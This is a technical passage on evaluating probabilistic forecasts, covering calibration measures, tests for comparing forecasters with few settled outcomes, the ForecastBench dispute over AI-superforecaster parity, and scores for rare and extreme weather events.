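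Suppose five forecasts of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the event happened. The second outcome is higher than the third, which breaks the rule that fitted frequencies must never decrease, so the algorithm replaces both with their average of 0.5. The fitted frequencies are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the algorithm stops because none is lower than the one before. With more data, it keeps pooling neighbours until no violations remain. Each flat stretch of the curve acts as a bin, but the data determine where it begins and ends.

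The fit also yields a version of Murphy's split. Miscalibration is the amount by which the score would improve if the fitted frequencies replaced the forecasts. Discrimination is the amount by which those fitted frequencies beat the base rate. If the forecasts take only a few values and the observed frequencies never decrease, these equal Murphy's reliability and resolution. For Niamey the results were:

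| Rain forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Forecasting the base rate every day would have scored 0.244, which is better than the uncorrected ensemble did. The ensemble often predicted rain too confidently. When its probability was between 40% and 81%, for example, it rained on 48% of days. Its forecasts still contained useful information, since replacing its probabilities with the fitted frequencies would have improved the score to 0.200.

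That figure overstates the ensemble's performance, because the fit is graded on the same outcomes used to make it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that such a fit always has zero calibration error on the data used to make it. The actual statistical correction reached only 0.232. CORP also assumes that frequencies never fall as probabilities rise. If a model's 90% forecasts come true less often than its 70% forecasts, the method will hide the difference.

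### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually report expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the absolute gaps in the bins:

ECE = Σ w_k |p_k − f_k|.

In the example, the ECE is 0.10, so the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average. This is easier to interpret than a reliability term of 0.01. The two measures are different, although *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) equates them in a footnote. ECE is not a proper score, because a forecaster can bring it to zero by always stating the base rate.

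Both measures overstate miscalibration on average in small samples, because chance moves the observed frequencies away from the forecast probabilities and neither measure lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. The following table gives the average results for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, with independent outcomes. The correct value for every entry is zero.

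| Settled questions | Reliability term | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.056 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 3,000 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 would normally count as poor, but it is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get on only 30 questions. Evaluators of long-range forecasts may wait years for more than 30 questions to be settled. They should at least compare the ECE with what a calibrated forecaster would get on the same questions.

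### Ensembles and other forecasts of quantities

A probabilistic forecast of a quantity such as temperature gives a distribution rather than a single probability to compare with a frequency, so meteorologists check where the outcome falls within that distribution. With an ensemble, they sort the runs from lowest to highest and note the outcome's rank among them. Ten runs give eleven possible positions, from below all the runs to above all of them. In a calibrated ensemble each position is equally likely, so a histogram of ranks over many forecasts should be roughly flat.

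A U-shaped histogram means outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, usually because its spread is too small. A dome-shaped histogram means the spread is too large. A sloped histogram indicates bias. If outcomes fall too often in the highest ranks, the forecasts are too low.

For forecasts that give a full distribution instead of separate runs, the equivalent is the probability integral transform histogram. For each forecast, the evaluator computes F(x), the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome. If the forecast gave a 90% chance of at most 25 degrees and the temperature was 25, F(x) is 0.9. For calibrated forecasts, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the histogram's shapes mean the same as before.

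Miscalibrated forecasts can still produce a flat histogram because opposite errors can cancel, as the meteorologist Thomas Hamill showed in 2001. Suppose an ensemble of three runs is too warm in winter and too cold in summer. In winter the outcome falls into the four positions, from coldest to warmest, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and in summer the percentages are reversed. Over the whole year, each position gets 25%. Separate histograms for each season would reveal the problem, but they need more outcomes. Opposite biases can also produce a U-shaped histogram, in which case widening the ensemble is the wrong remedy.

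Another check compares an ensemble's spread with its error. If the outcome and the m runs are independent draws from the same distribution, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean should be (1 + 1/m) times the average variance of the runs. A larger error means that the ensemble is overconfident. This ratio can hold on average even if the spread is the same every day, so forecasters also check whether errors are larger on days when the spread is larger.

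Machine-learned weather models often fail these checks because the ranges they give are too narrow. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that the ranges from AI ensembles usually contained the outcome less often than they should, although the ranges for some rain forecasts contained it too often. The problem can worsen as forecasts reach further ahead. In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), the learned model StormScope was better calibrated than a physics-based system for the first two hours, but both had too little spread in the third. Training can also contribute. In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025), training the model on longer sequences of forecast steps sometimes shrank the spread faster than the error.

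### How well calibrated language models are

Published results for language models range from good to very poor. Some of the best come from Yang and colleagues, who gave 23 models the same news and prediction-market prices for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.041, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. Averaged over seven models, the day-ahead football forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) also broadly matched observed frequencies.

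Other tests found overconfidence. According to Li and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than always predicting the base rate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small model trained for forecasting had a stated confidence of about 50% in answers that were right about 37% of the time.

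The same model can be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly on another. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had ECEs of 0.022 and 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When the question was whether a future advance would prove feasible, every model tested had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31. A model with a good record on sport and elections may therefore not be calibrated about, say, new medical treatments. ForecastBench reported in 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, but this doesn't show that they were as well calibrated, because two systems with the same Brier score can differ in calibration.

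Few researchers break calibration down by delay. Yang and colleagues found that Brier scores generally improved as events came closer to settling, but events also become more predictable as they approach, so this doesn't show whether calibration improved. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that calibration error generally grew as a model of hospital patients' records forecast further ahead. Calibration over ten-year delays can't be measured directly yet, because language models haven't been making forecasts for that long.

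### Recalibrating on settled questions

If a forecaster's 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, users can simply read "80%" as "70%". Recalibration does this systematically, by fitting a correction to settled questions and applying it to new ones. One common method is the monotone fit behind CORP. Another, Platt scaling, converts each probability into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits two numbers, a and b:

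new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

With a = 0 and b = 0.61, this turns 80% into 70% and 20% into 30%, which is the correction the forecaster in the first example needs. A positive b keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the method can't help a forecaster who can't tell which events are more likely.

Recalibration doesn't always help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports small preliminary gains for the language model Kimi K2.5, but no statistically clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can also use settled questions to train the model itself. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with the logarithmic score on 5,120 settled questions. On 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. With only 293 questions, some of the remaining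 ECE is probably due to chance variation. The training questions took days to weeks to settle.

All of these methods assume that the relationship between stated probabilities and outcomes will be the same on the new questions as on the settled ones. In weather forecasting, this assumption can hold even when the forecasting model changes. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) fitted 90% ranges to forecasts from older versions of the European Centre's model and tested them on versions introduced from 2019 to 2021. At five to seven days ahead, the ranges contained the outcome 90 to 91% of the time. Corrections for longer delays rely on less data. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026), which covers tropical cyclone intensity, found that recalibrated ranges performed less consistently at longer delays, where fewer storms were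 available.

With delays of years, the assumption is much harder to defend. Corrections learned from questions that settle in weeks may not suit questions that take a decade, and the long-range questions that settle early are not a fair sample. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 200 events happening between 2026 and 2040. About 60 will happen, and if they are spread evenly over the period, about 17 will have happened by 2030. Only those 17 questions will have settled, all as "yes". Anyone who recalibrated on them would conclude that events given a 30% chance always happen. The evaluator can avoid this by also asking, in 2026, how likely each event is to happen by 2030. All 200 of those questions will have settled by then, but they test only the first few years of the forecast.

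## Comparing forecasts when few outcomes are known

Suppose a ministry is choosing between two forecasting systems. One has an average Brier score of 0.18 and the other 0.20. The first looks better, but it may just have been lucky. Whether the ministry can rule out luck depends mostly on how many outcomes are known.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

If both systems answered the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one system's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. If n independent questions have settled and the differences have a standard deviation of s, luck typically moves this average by about s/√n, the standard error. In a paired test, the evaluator divides the average difference by the standard error. At the usual 5% level, she calls the difference significant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so she will wrongly find a difference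 between two equally good systems 5% of the time.

She also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. For an 80% chance, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so she needs

n = (2.8 × s/d)².

The table assumes that s is 0.15, which is plausible for Brier scores but varies from one pair of systems to another.

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed | Time at one a day | Time at one a month |
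|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 10 weeks | 6 years |
| 0.02 | 441 | 15 months | 37 years |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 5 years | 147 years |

The ministry's two systems differ by 0.02, so it needs about 441 questions.

Comparing the systems on the same questions helps a lot, because forecasters tend to do badly on the same ones. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, note that weather and climate models do too. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.82 with the other's. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the table. If the two systems answered separate sets of questions, the evaluator would need about 2,450 questions for each. Tests that ignore the correlation lose the same advantage. DelSole warns in a set of slides that meteorologists who used such tests may have missed some real improvements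 in their models.

### Linked outcomes count for less

These sums assume independent questions. Daily forecasts often aren't independent, since a system that handles a drought well may beat its rival every day until the drought ends. Let r be the correlation between one day's score difference and the next day's, and suppose it fades to r² after two days, r³ after three, and so on. The variance of the average difference is then larger by a factor of

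1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r),

so n cases count as only about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. If r is 0.8, that is a ninth of n. The 441 daily outcomes are worth 49, and the evaluator needs almost 11 years of them instead of 15 months. What matters here is the correlation between score differences, which can be low even when the weather itself hardly changes. If both systems misjudge the drought equally, it favours neither of them.

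Questions that depend on the same election or recession are linked in a similar way. If the score differences on any two of m questions have a correlation of c, the m questions count as m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. With c = 0.1, a hundred questions about next year's economy count as about nine independent questions. Ten thousand count as just under ten, which is the limit however many questions are added. To learn more, the evaluator has to wait for a year with different economic conditions.

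Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test (1995), which can estimate the correlation over time from the data and widen the standard error to match. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), the test relies on a large-sample approximation and assumes that the statistical behaviour of the series doesn't change over time. Both are hard to defend with a few dozen outcomes spread over decades.

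### Counting wins

DelSole and Tippett propose a simpler test. A line on a graph goes up one step each time system A does better than system B, and down one step each time B does better. If each system is equally likely to win each time, and the wins are independent, the line follows a random walk. After N questions it will be within about 2√N steps of zero 95% of the time. With 100 questions the limits are ±20, so A needs at least 61 wins to cross the upper one. Winning five out of five isn't enough, because a fair coin gives five identical results one time in sixteen, which is more than 5% of the time.

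They tried this on forecasts of the Pacific sea temperatures that define El Niño, made two and a half months ahead. Within a few years of 1999, every other model was significantly better than CFSv2, an American physics-based model. The likely cause was that in late 1998 the system that sets the model's starting state began using new satellite data, which made the correction for the model's past errors out of date. A simple regression on recent temperatures also did significantly better than all but two of the physics-based models.

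The random-walk test needs no assumption about the distribution of error sizes because it ignores them. This can change the conclusion, as it did in a tournament Metaculus ran in spring 2026, where a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading AI bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, which would put the random walk at about +27, outside its limits of ±20. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. On average the professionals were only 1.25 points ahead on Metaculus's scale, which is based on the logarithmic score, and that lead was not significant (one-sided p = 0.247). A client who cares about the size of errors would therefore have had little reason to prefer the professionals.

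Correlation over time is also a problem for this test. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, such as using only some of the months, but errors remained correlated even after a year, and the conclusions depended on the correction used. They recommend leaving the test uncorrected and stating that it checks for independent, fair coin tosses. A significant result may then just reflect a long streak. They argue that this is still useful, because if a model that did better yesterday tends to do better tomorrow, forecasters should prefer it. That is sensible for monthly forecasts, but with a ten-year delay the streak may well be over before anyone knows it happened.

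### Checking results as they arrive

People rarely wait until a planned number of questions has settled before looking at a leaderboard. The 5% error rate applies only to a single look, planned in advance. If an evaluator tests two equally good systems ten times at regular intervals, she has about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant difference. If she keeps checking forever, she is certain to find one. The same is true of the random walk, so a line that crosses its limits at some point isn't enough to show a significant difference.

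Choe and Ramdas offer a method that allows constant checking. A hypothetical sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each question against the claim that A is no better than B on average. If the claim is true, the terms of the bets give her no expected profit, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the sceptic's winnings at any time and reject the claim if they reach 20 dollars. The same mathematics gives a confidence sequence, a running range for the average difference between A and B that has a 95% chance of being right throughout.

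The method requires only scores with an upper and lower limit, such as Brier scores. It works even when outcomes depend on one another or conditions change over time. But it estimates only which forecaster had the advantage on the questions already asked, and that advantage may not hold for later questions, such as those about the next recession.

An earlier method by Henzi and Ziegel also allows constant checking but tests a stronger claim, that A is never expected to do better than B. Showing that A is slightly better on Sundays would disprove this claim, even if A is much worse on every other day. Choe and Ramdas's version tests average performance, which is closer to what most users want to know. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to many forecasters at once.

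Constant checking makes the ranges wider. In the simplest case, a confidence sequence is at best about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary 95% range, so it needs about 2.4 times as many outcomes to be equally precise. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 on the Brier score, but it took roughly 10,000 games, or four seasons, to establish that they were better. They also compared three ways of correcting one-day rain forecasts at four European airports, using 1,128 to 1,809 days of data from each. Only four of the twelve comparisons showed a clear difference.

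Long delays cause a further difficulty, because the standard method assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel handle this by dividing the forecasts into separate streams, so that within each stream every outcome arrives before the next forecast, and averaging the winnings across the streams. A system that issues a ten-year forecast every month would need 120 streams, each with one outcome a decade. Averaging also loses part of the guarantee about stopping at any time. Choe and Ramdas call it a challenging open problem to find a more powerful test and a confidence sequence for delayed forecasts.

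### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The best-known comparison of AI systems with top human forecasters comes from ForecastBench. Half of its questions are the data-series questions, with delays of up to ten years before the outcome is known. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters give one forecast for each.

The human scores date from July 2024, when Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each was assigned 20 questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about the first half, then could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The median superforecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for a sample of the public and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The scores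 covered delays of up to 180 days. For market questions that hadn't settled, the researchers used the latest crowd forecast in place of an outcome.

AI systems have since received new questions every two weeks, but the organisers haven't tested the superforecasters again. To compare the two, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts each score for the question's difficulty (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes the adjustment for market questions, where difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If a forecaster gave 70% to an event that happened and the market price was 60%, her adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Data-series questions have no market price, so the organisers must estimate difficulty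 from how other forecasters did. The superforecasters and a system from 2026 have no questions in common, so they can be compared only through models that took part in several rounds.

In July 2026, ForecastBench's organisers announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 14% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

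That lead was very small. In August, Dominus calculated adjusted scores on market questions of −0.0220 for Cassi and −0.0173 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 settled market questions, which count as much towards the overall result as 521 data-series questions. The score's 95% range is −0.035 to −0.002, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If Cassi's scores vary as much, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size would require about 3,000 independent market questions on each side.

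The delays were also short. Cassi's system dates from 10 May 2026, 67 days before the announcement, so only its 7-day and 30-day data-series forecasts could have settled by then. Even the benchmark's oldest three-year forecasts won't settle until 2027.

The leaderboard's scale makes changes over time hard to interpret. Since March 2026 it has used the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged that the index isn't guaranteed to be a proper score, though the transformation doesn't affect the rankings. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although Dominus shows that their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.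 The index fell because the organisers include the average difficulty of the question pool when they convert scores, and the average question had become harder.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the comparison sets constantly improving machines against human performance measured two years earlier. It also complained that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". Its own research found that teams do better than individuals. The group stage in 2024 weakens this complaint somewhat, but a few days of discussion is less than Good Judgment's clients get, and its forecasters normally revise their estimates as news arrives.

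Some early results also did not last. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only data-series questions. Good Judgment pointed out that by April, as more questions were resolved, three of the four had fallen back below the superforecasters. Testing many systems adds to the problem because, as one forecaster remarks in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

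Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that some systems may be copying market prices. The organisers had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. But the superforecasters had also seen the prices, and both they and Cassi's system scored higher than copying the prices would have.

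It is less clear that either of them beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entrants against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were both significantly better. Dominus thinks the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the organisers singled out Cassi's system because it had scored well on largely the same questions, so it may have been chosen partly because it was lucky.

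Good Judgment cites, as evidence for human judgement, a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. It says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The test has far fewer outcomes than ForecastBench, because it went back only to November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight of these decisions a year.

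The organisers accept several of the criticisms. They say that their statistical extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than it fits AI superiority. They planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but do not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

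Metaculus has a more recent comparison, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead had fallen to 0.26 points, which was far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). This supports the view that the gap has become small, without relying on scores from 2024. But the questions resolve within months, so the comparison can't show who forecasts better over longer delays.

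### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

A test may show no significant difference between two systems because they perform equally well or because too few outcomes are known. Suppose one system's Brier score really is better by 0.02 on average, and the per-question differences again have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 100 independent questions, an evaluator has only a 27% chance of finding a significant difference.

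Metaculus's earlier tournaments show how misleading it can be to treat a non-significant difference as parity. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed the professionals by 8.9 points in the last quarter of 2024, but the difference wasn't significant (the 95% range ran from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead). In the next two quarters, the bots were significantly behind, by 17.7 and 20 points. Someone who took the first result as parity would have concluded that the bots had caught up and then fallen far behind again. Metaculus suggests they may simply have been about 15 points behind all along.

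DelSole and Tippett's comparison of El Niño models illustrates the same point. It found no significant difference between the models FLOR-A and NASA, or between NASA and CM2p1, yet FLOR-A was significantly better than CM2p1. If "no significant difference" meant "equally good", FLOR-A and CM2p1 would have been equally good too.

To show that two forecasters are about equally good, the evaluator has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Superforecasters beat the public by only 0.025 in 2024, so a margin of 0.02 would be far too wide. With a margin of 0.01, the evaluator would need about 1,930 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good forecasters are equivalent.

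Developers who only need to avoid a statistically significant difference benefit from having fewer outcomes, because real differences are then harder to detect. With 30 independent ten-year questions, one forecaster would have to be better than the other by about 0.077 for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is three times the gap between superforecasters and the public.

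## Verifying forecasts of rare and extreme events

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 looked very accurate, mainly because tornadoes are rare. He forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" 2,803 times, with these results:

| | Tornado happened | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Finley's forecasts of whether a tornado would occur were right 96.6% of the time. Always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, but would have given no warning of the tornadoes that did occur.

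Tests of AI weather models have the same problem. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) graded forecasts of extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead. A forecast that never included extreme heat was right 95% of the time. The AI models FuXi and ArchesWeather were right about 95% and 96% of the time, but at most lead times they caught less than a tenth of the extremes. A physics-based American model caught the most, 37% of extremes worldwide at ten days, but had the lowest accuracy.

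### Scores for yes-or-no warnings

Accuracy misleads here because correct negatives far outnumber everything else. Meteorologists therefore calculate other scores from the same four counts:

| Score | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 0.549 |
| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 0.720 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives) | 0.026 |
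| Threat score | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.228 |
| Peirce skill score | hit rate − false alarm rate | 0.523 |

A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets zero on both the threat score and the Peirce score, so Finley easily outscores her. The hit rate is of little use alone because a forecaster can raise it to 1 by warning every day. The threat score leaves out correct negatives and counts misses and false alarms equally.

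The Peirce score uses all four counts, but for rare events it hardly penalises false alarms. Each extra hit would have added 1/51 to Finley's score, while each extra false alarm would have subtracted only 1/2,752. His score would still have risen if he had issued 53 more false alarms for every extra hit. JWGFVR suggests that the score may be more useful for frequent events.

These scores also approach uninformative values as events become rarer. For example, a forecaster might warn exactly as often as the event happens and have a hit rate equal to the square root of the base rate.

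| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Threat score | Peirce score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 86.3% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 98.2% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Her accuracy approaches 100% and her threat and Peirce scores approach zero, but neither trend is a good measure of her ability. Random warnings issued as often as hers would have a hit rate equal to the base rate, so she catches about 3 times as many events as chance would in the first row and 32 times as many in the last.

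In 2011 Ferro and Stephenson proposed extremal dependence indices to avoid this problem. If h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate, the simplest index is

(log f − log h) / (log f + log h).

The index is 0 for random warnings, for which h = f, and 1 if the forecaster warns of every event. The logarithms matter because the hit rate h of imperfect forecasts often falls roughly as a power of the base rate s. If h = sᵇ and the forecaster warns as often as the event happens, then f is close to s when s is small. The index is then close to (1 − b)/(1 + b), however rare the event. In the table b is ½, so the index approaches ⅓ as the event becomes rarer. The index for Finley's forecasts is 0.72.

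The index still requires enough events to estimate the hit rate, h. With only three events on record, one more hit could change h from 1/3 to 2/3. If there are no hits, log h is undefined.

### Small probabilities

Probability forecasts of rare events are also hard to grade. The Brier score, for example, barely penalises a forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1%.

The logarithmic penalty is about 170 times larger, but that score also varies much more from case to case. Suppose an evaluator uses the paired test to compare this forecaster with another who correctly says 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she would need roughly 3,800 independent questions with the Brier score and 2,100 with the logarithmic score.

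She could learn that 0.1% is too low much sooner by counting events. In 300 independent questions, two or more events would happen about 80% of the time if the true chance of each is 1%, but less than 4% of the time if it is 0.1%. Still, 300 is a lot of questions if each is about a different disaster.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often ignore disaster forecasts until a disaster happens. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) cites the case as an example of a wider problem, which is that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasts only after disasters.

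If the Brier score is calculated only for cases where a disaster occurred, a forecast of p scores (1 − p)², so a forecast of 100% always gets the best score.

The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the extremist. But on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist did better, with a mean squared error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

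Evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes also makes good forecasts look too cautious. In an example adapted from *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a shop that reviews its demand forecasts only for days when the strawberries sold out by noon will find that the forecasts were too low. The shortfall grows with the outcome. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the best possible forecast given the available information is on average a third of the outcome, so it falls short by an average of 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 3.

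An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by taking all the days for which a forecaster predicted extreme heat and checking what happened. But as Loveday and Hertneky (2025) point out in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, selecting cases where either the forecast or the outcome was extreme doesn't fix the problem.

### Threshold-weighted scores

An evaluator can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration if she decides in advance which values matter, then grades every forecast on those values. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight w(y) to the usual formula:

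twCRPS = ∫ w(y) (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

F(y) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most y, and x is the value that occurs. To focus on values above a threshold t, the evaluator sets the weight w(y) to 1 for y ≥ t and to 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to replacing every forecast value and outcome below t with t, then computing the ordinary CRPS.

Suppose one day in five reaches 40 degrees, the others reach only 30, and nobody can tell in advance which will be hot. With a threshold of 35 degrees, three forecasters would score as follows (lower is better):

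| Forecast chance of 40 degrees | Score on a cool day | Score on a hot day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

On hot days alone, the forecaster who always predicts 40 degrees comes first. Over all days, the honest forecast of 20% does.

The weighted score also put Lerch and colleagues' extremist back in last place, with 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the best forecaster. But it barely separated the best forecaster from one who used only the base rate, who scored 0.019. The ordinary CRPS separated those two much more clearly, with 0.46 for the best forecaster and 0.57 for the base-rate forecaster. Weighting emphasizes the extremes without adding evidence about them, and in several of the simulations, tests based on weighted scores were no better at detecting differences than tests based on ordinary ones.

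### Tail calibration

A forecaster can beat her rivals on a weighted score even if her probabilities for extremes are systematically too high or too low, so meteorologists also check tail calibration. One of the two parts of this check compares the number of outcomes above a threshold with the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding that threshold.

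The second part checks how far the outcomes went beyond the threshold. For each outcome x above t, the evaluator computes

(F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and x. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This part uses only extreme outcomes, but it doesn't reward forecasters for overstating the chance of an extreme, because it also uses only the part of the forecast above the threshold.

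*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to forecasts of heat over land in 2022. It counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. At a lead time of three days, records happened 1.48 times as often as the European Centre's physics-based ensemble implied. A standard statistical correction overshot, lowering the ratio to 0.72. For two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the ratios were about 0.97 and 0.95, and the margins by which temperatures broke records also fitted their forecasts well.

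These checks need outcomes to count, so they don't work beyond the most extreme outcome on record. Average scores hardly help there either. If a forecaster wrongly leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance that a river will rise five metres above its normal range, her expected CRPS gets worse by only about five thousandths of a millimetre. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that no proper score can reliably distinguish forecasts by certain properties of their tails, such as how quickly the probabilities of ever larger extremes fall away. Confidence in those probabilities has to come from another source, such as physical theory.

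### How AI weather models do on extremes

Early tests of AI weather models on extreme events were discouraging. A case study of Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023, found that AI models underestimated its strongest winds. Dacre and colleagues (2026) found that AI models also underestimate the strength of mid-latitude storms across the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any cyclones of category 3 or above. It forecast global weather about as accurately as before but could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones.

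In a study that first appeared in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record heat, cold and wind. All three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, compared with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins, which the researchers took as a sign that AI models struggle to extrapolate.

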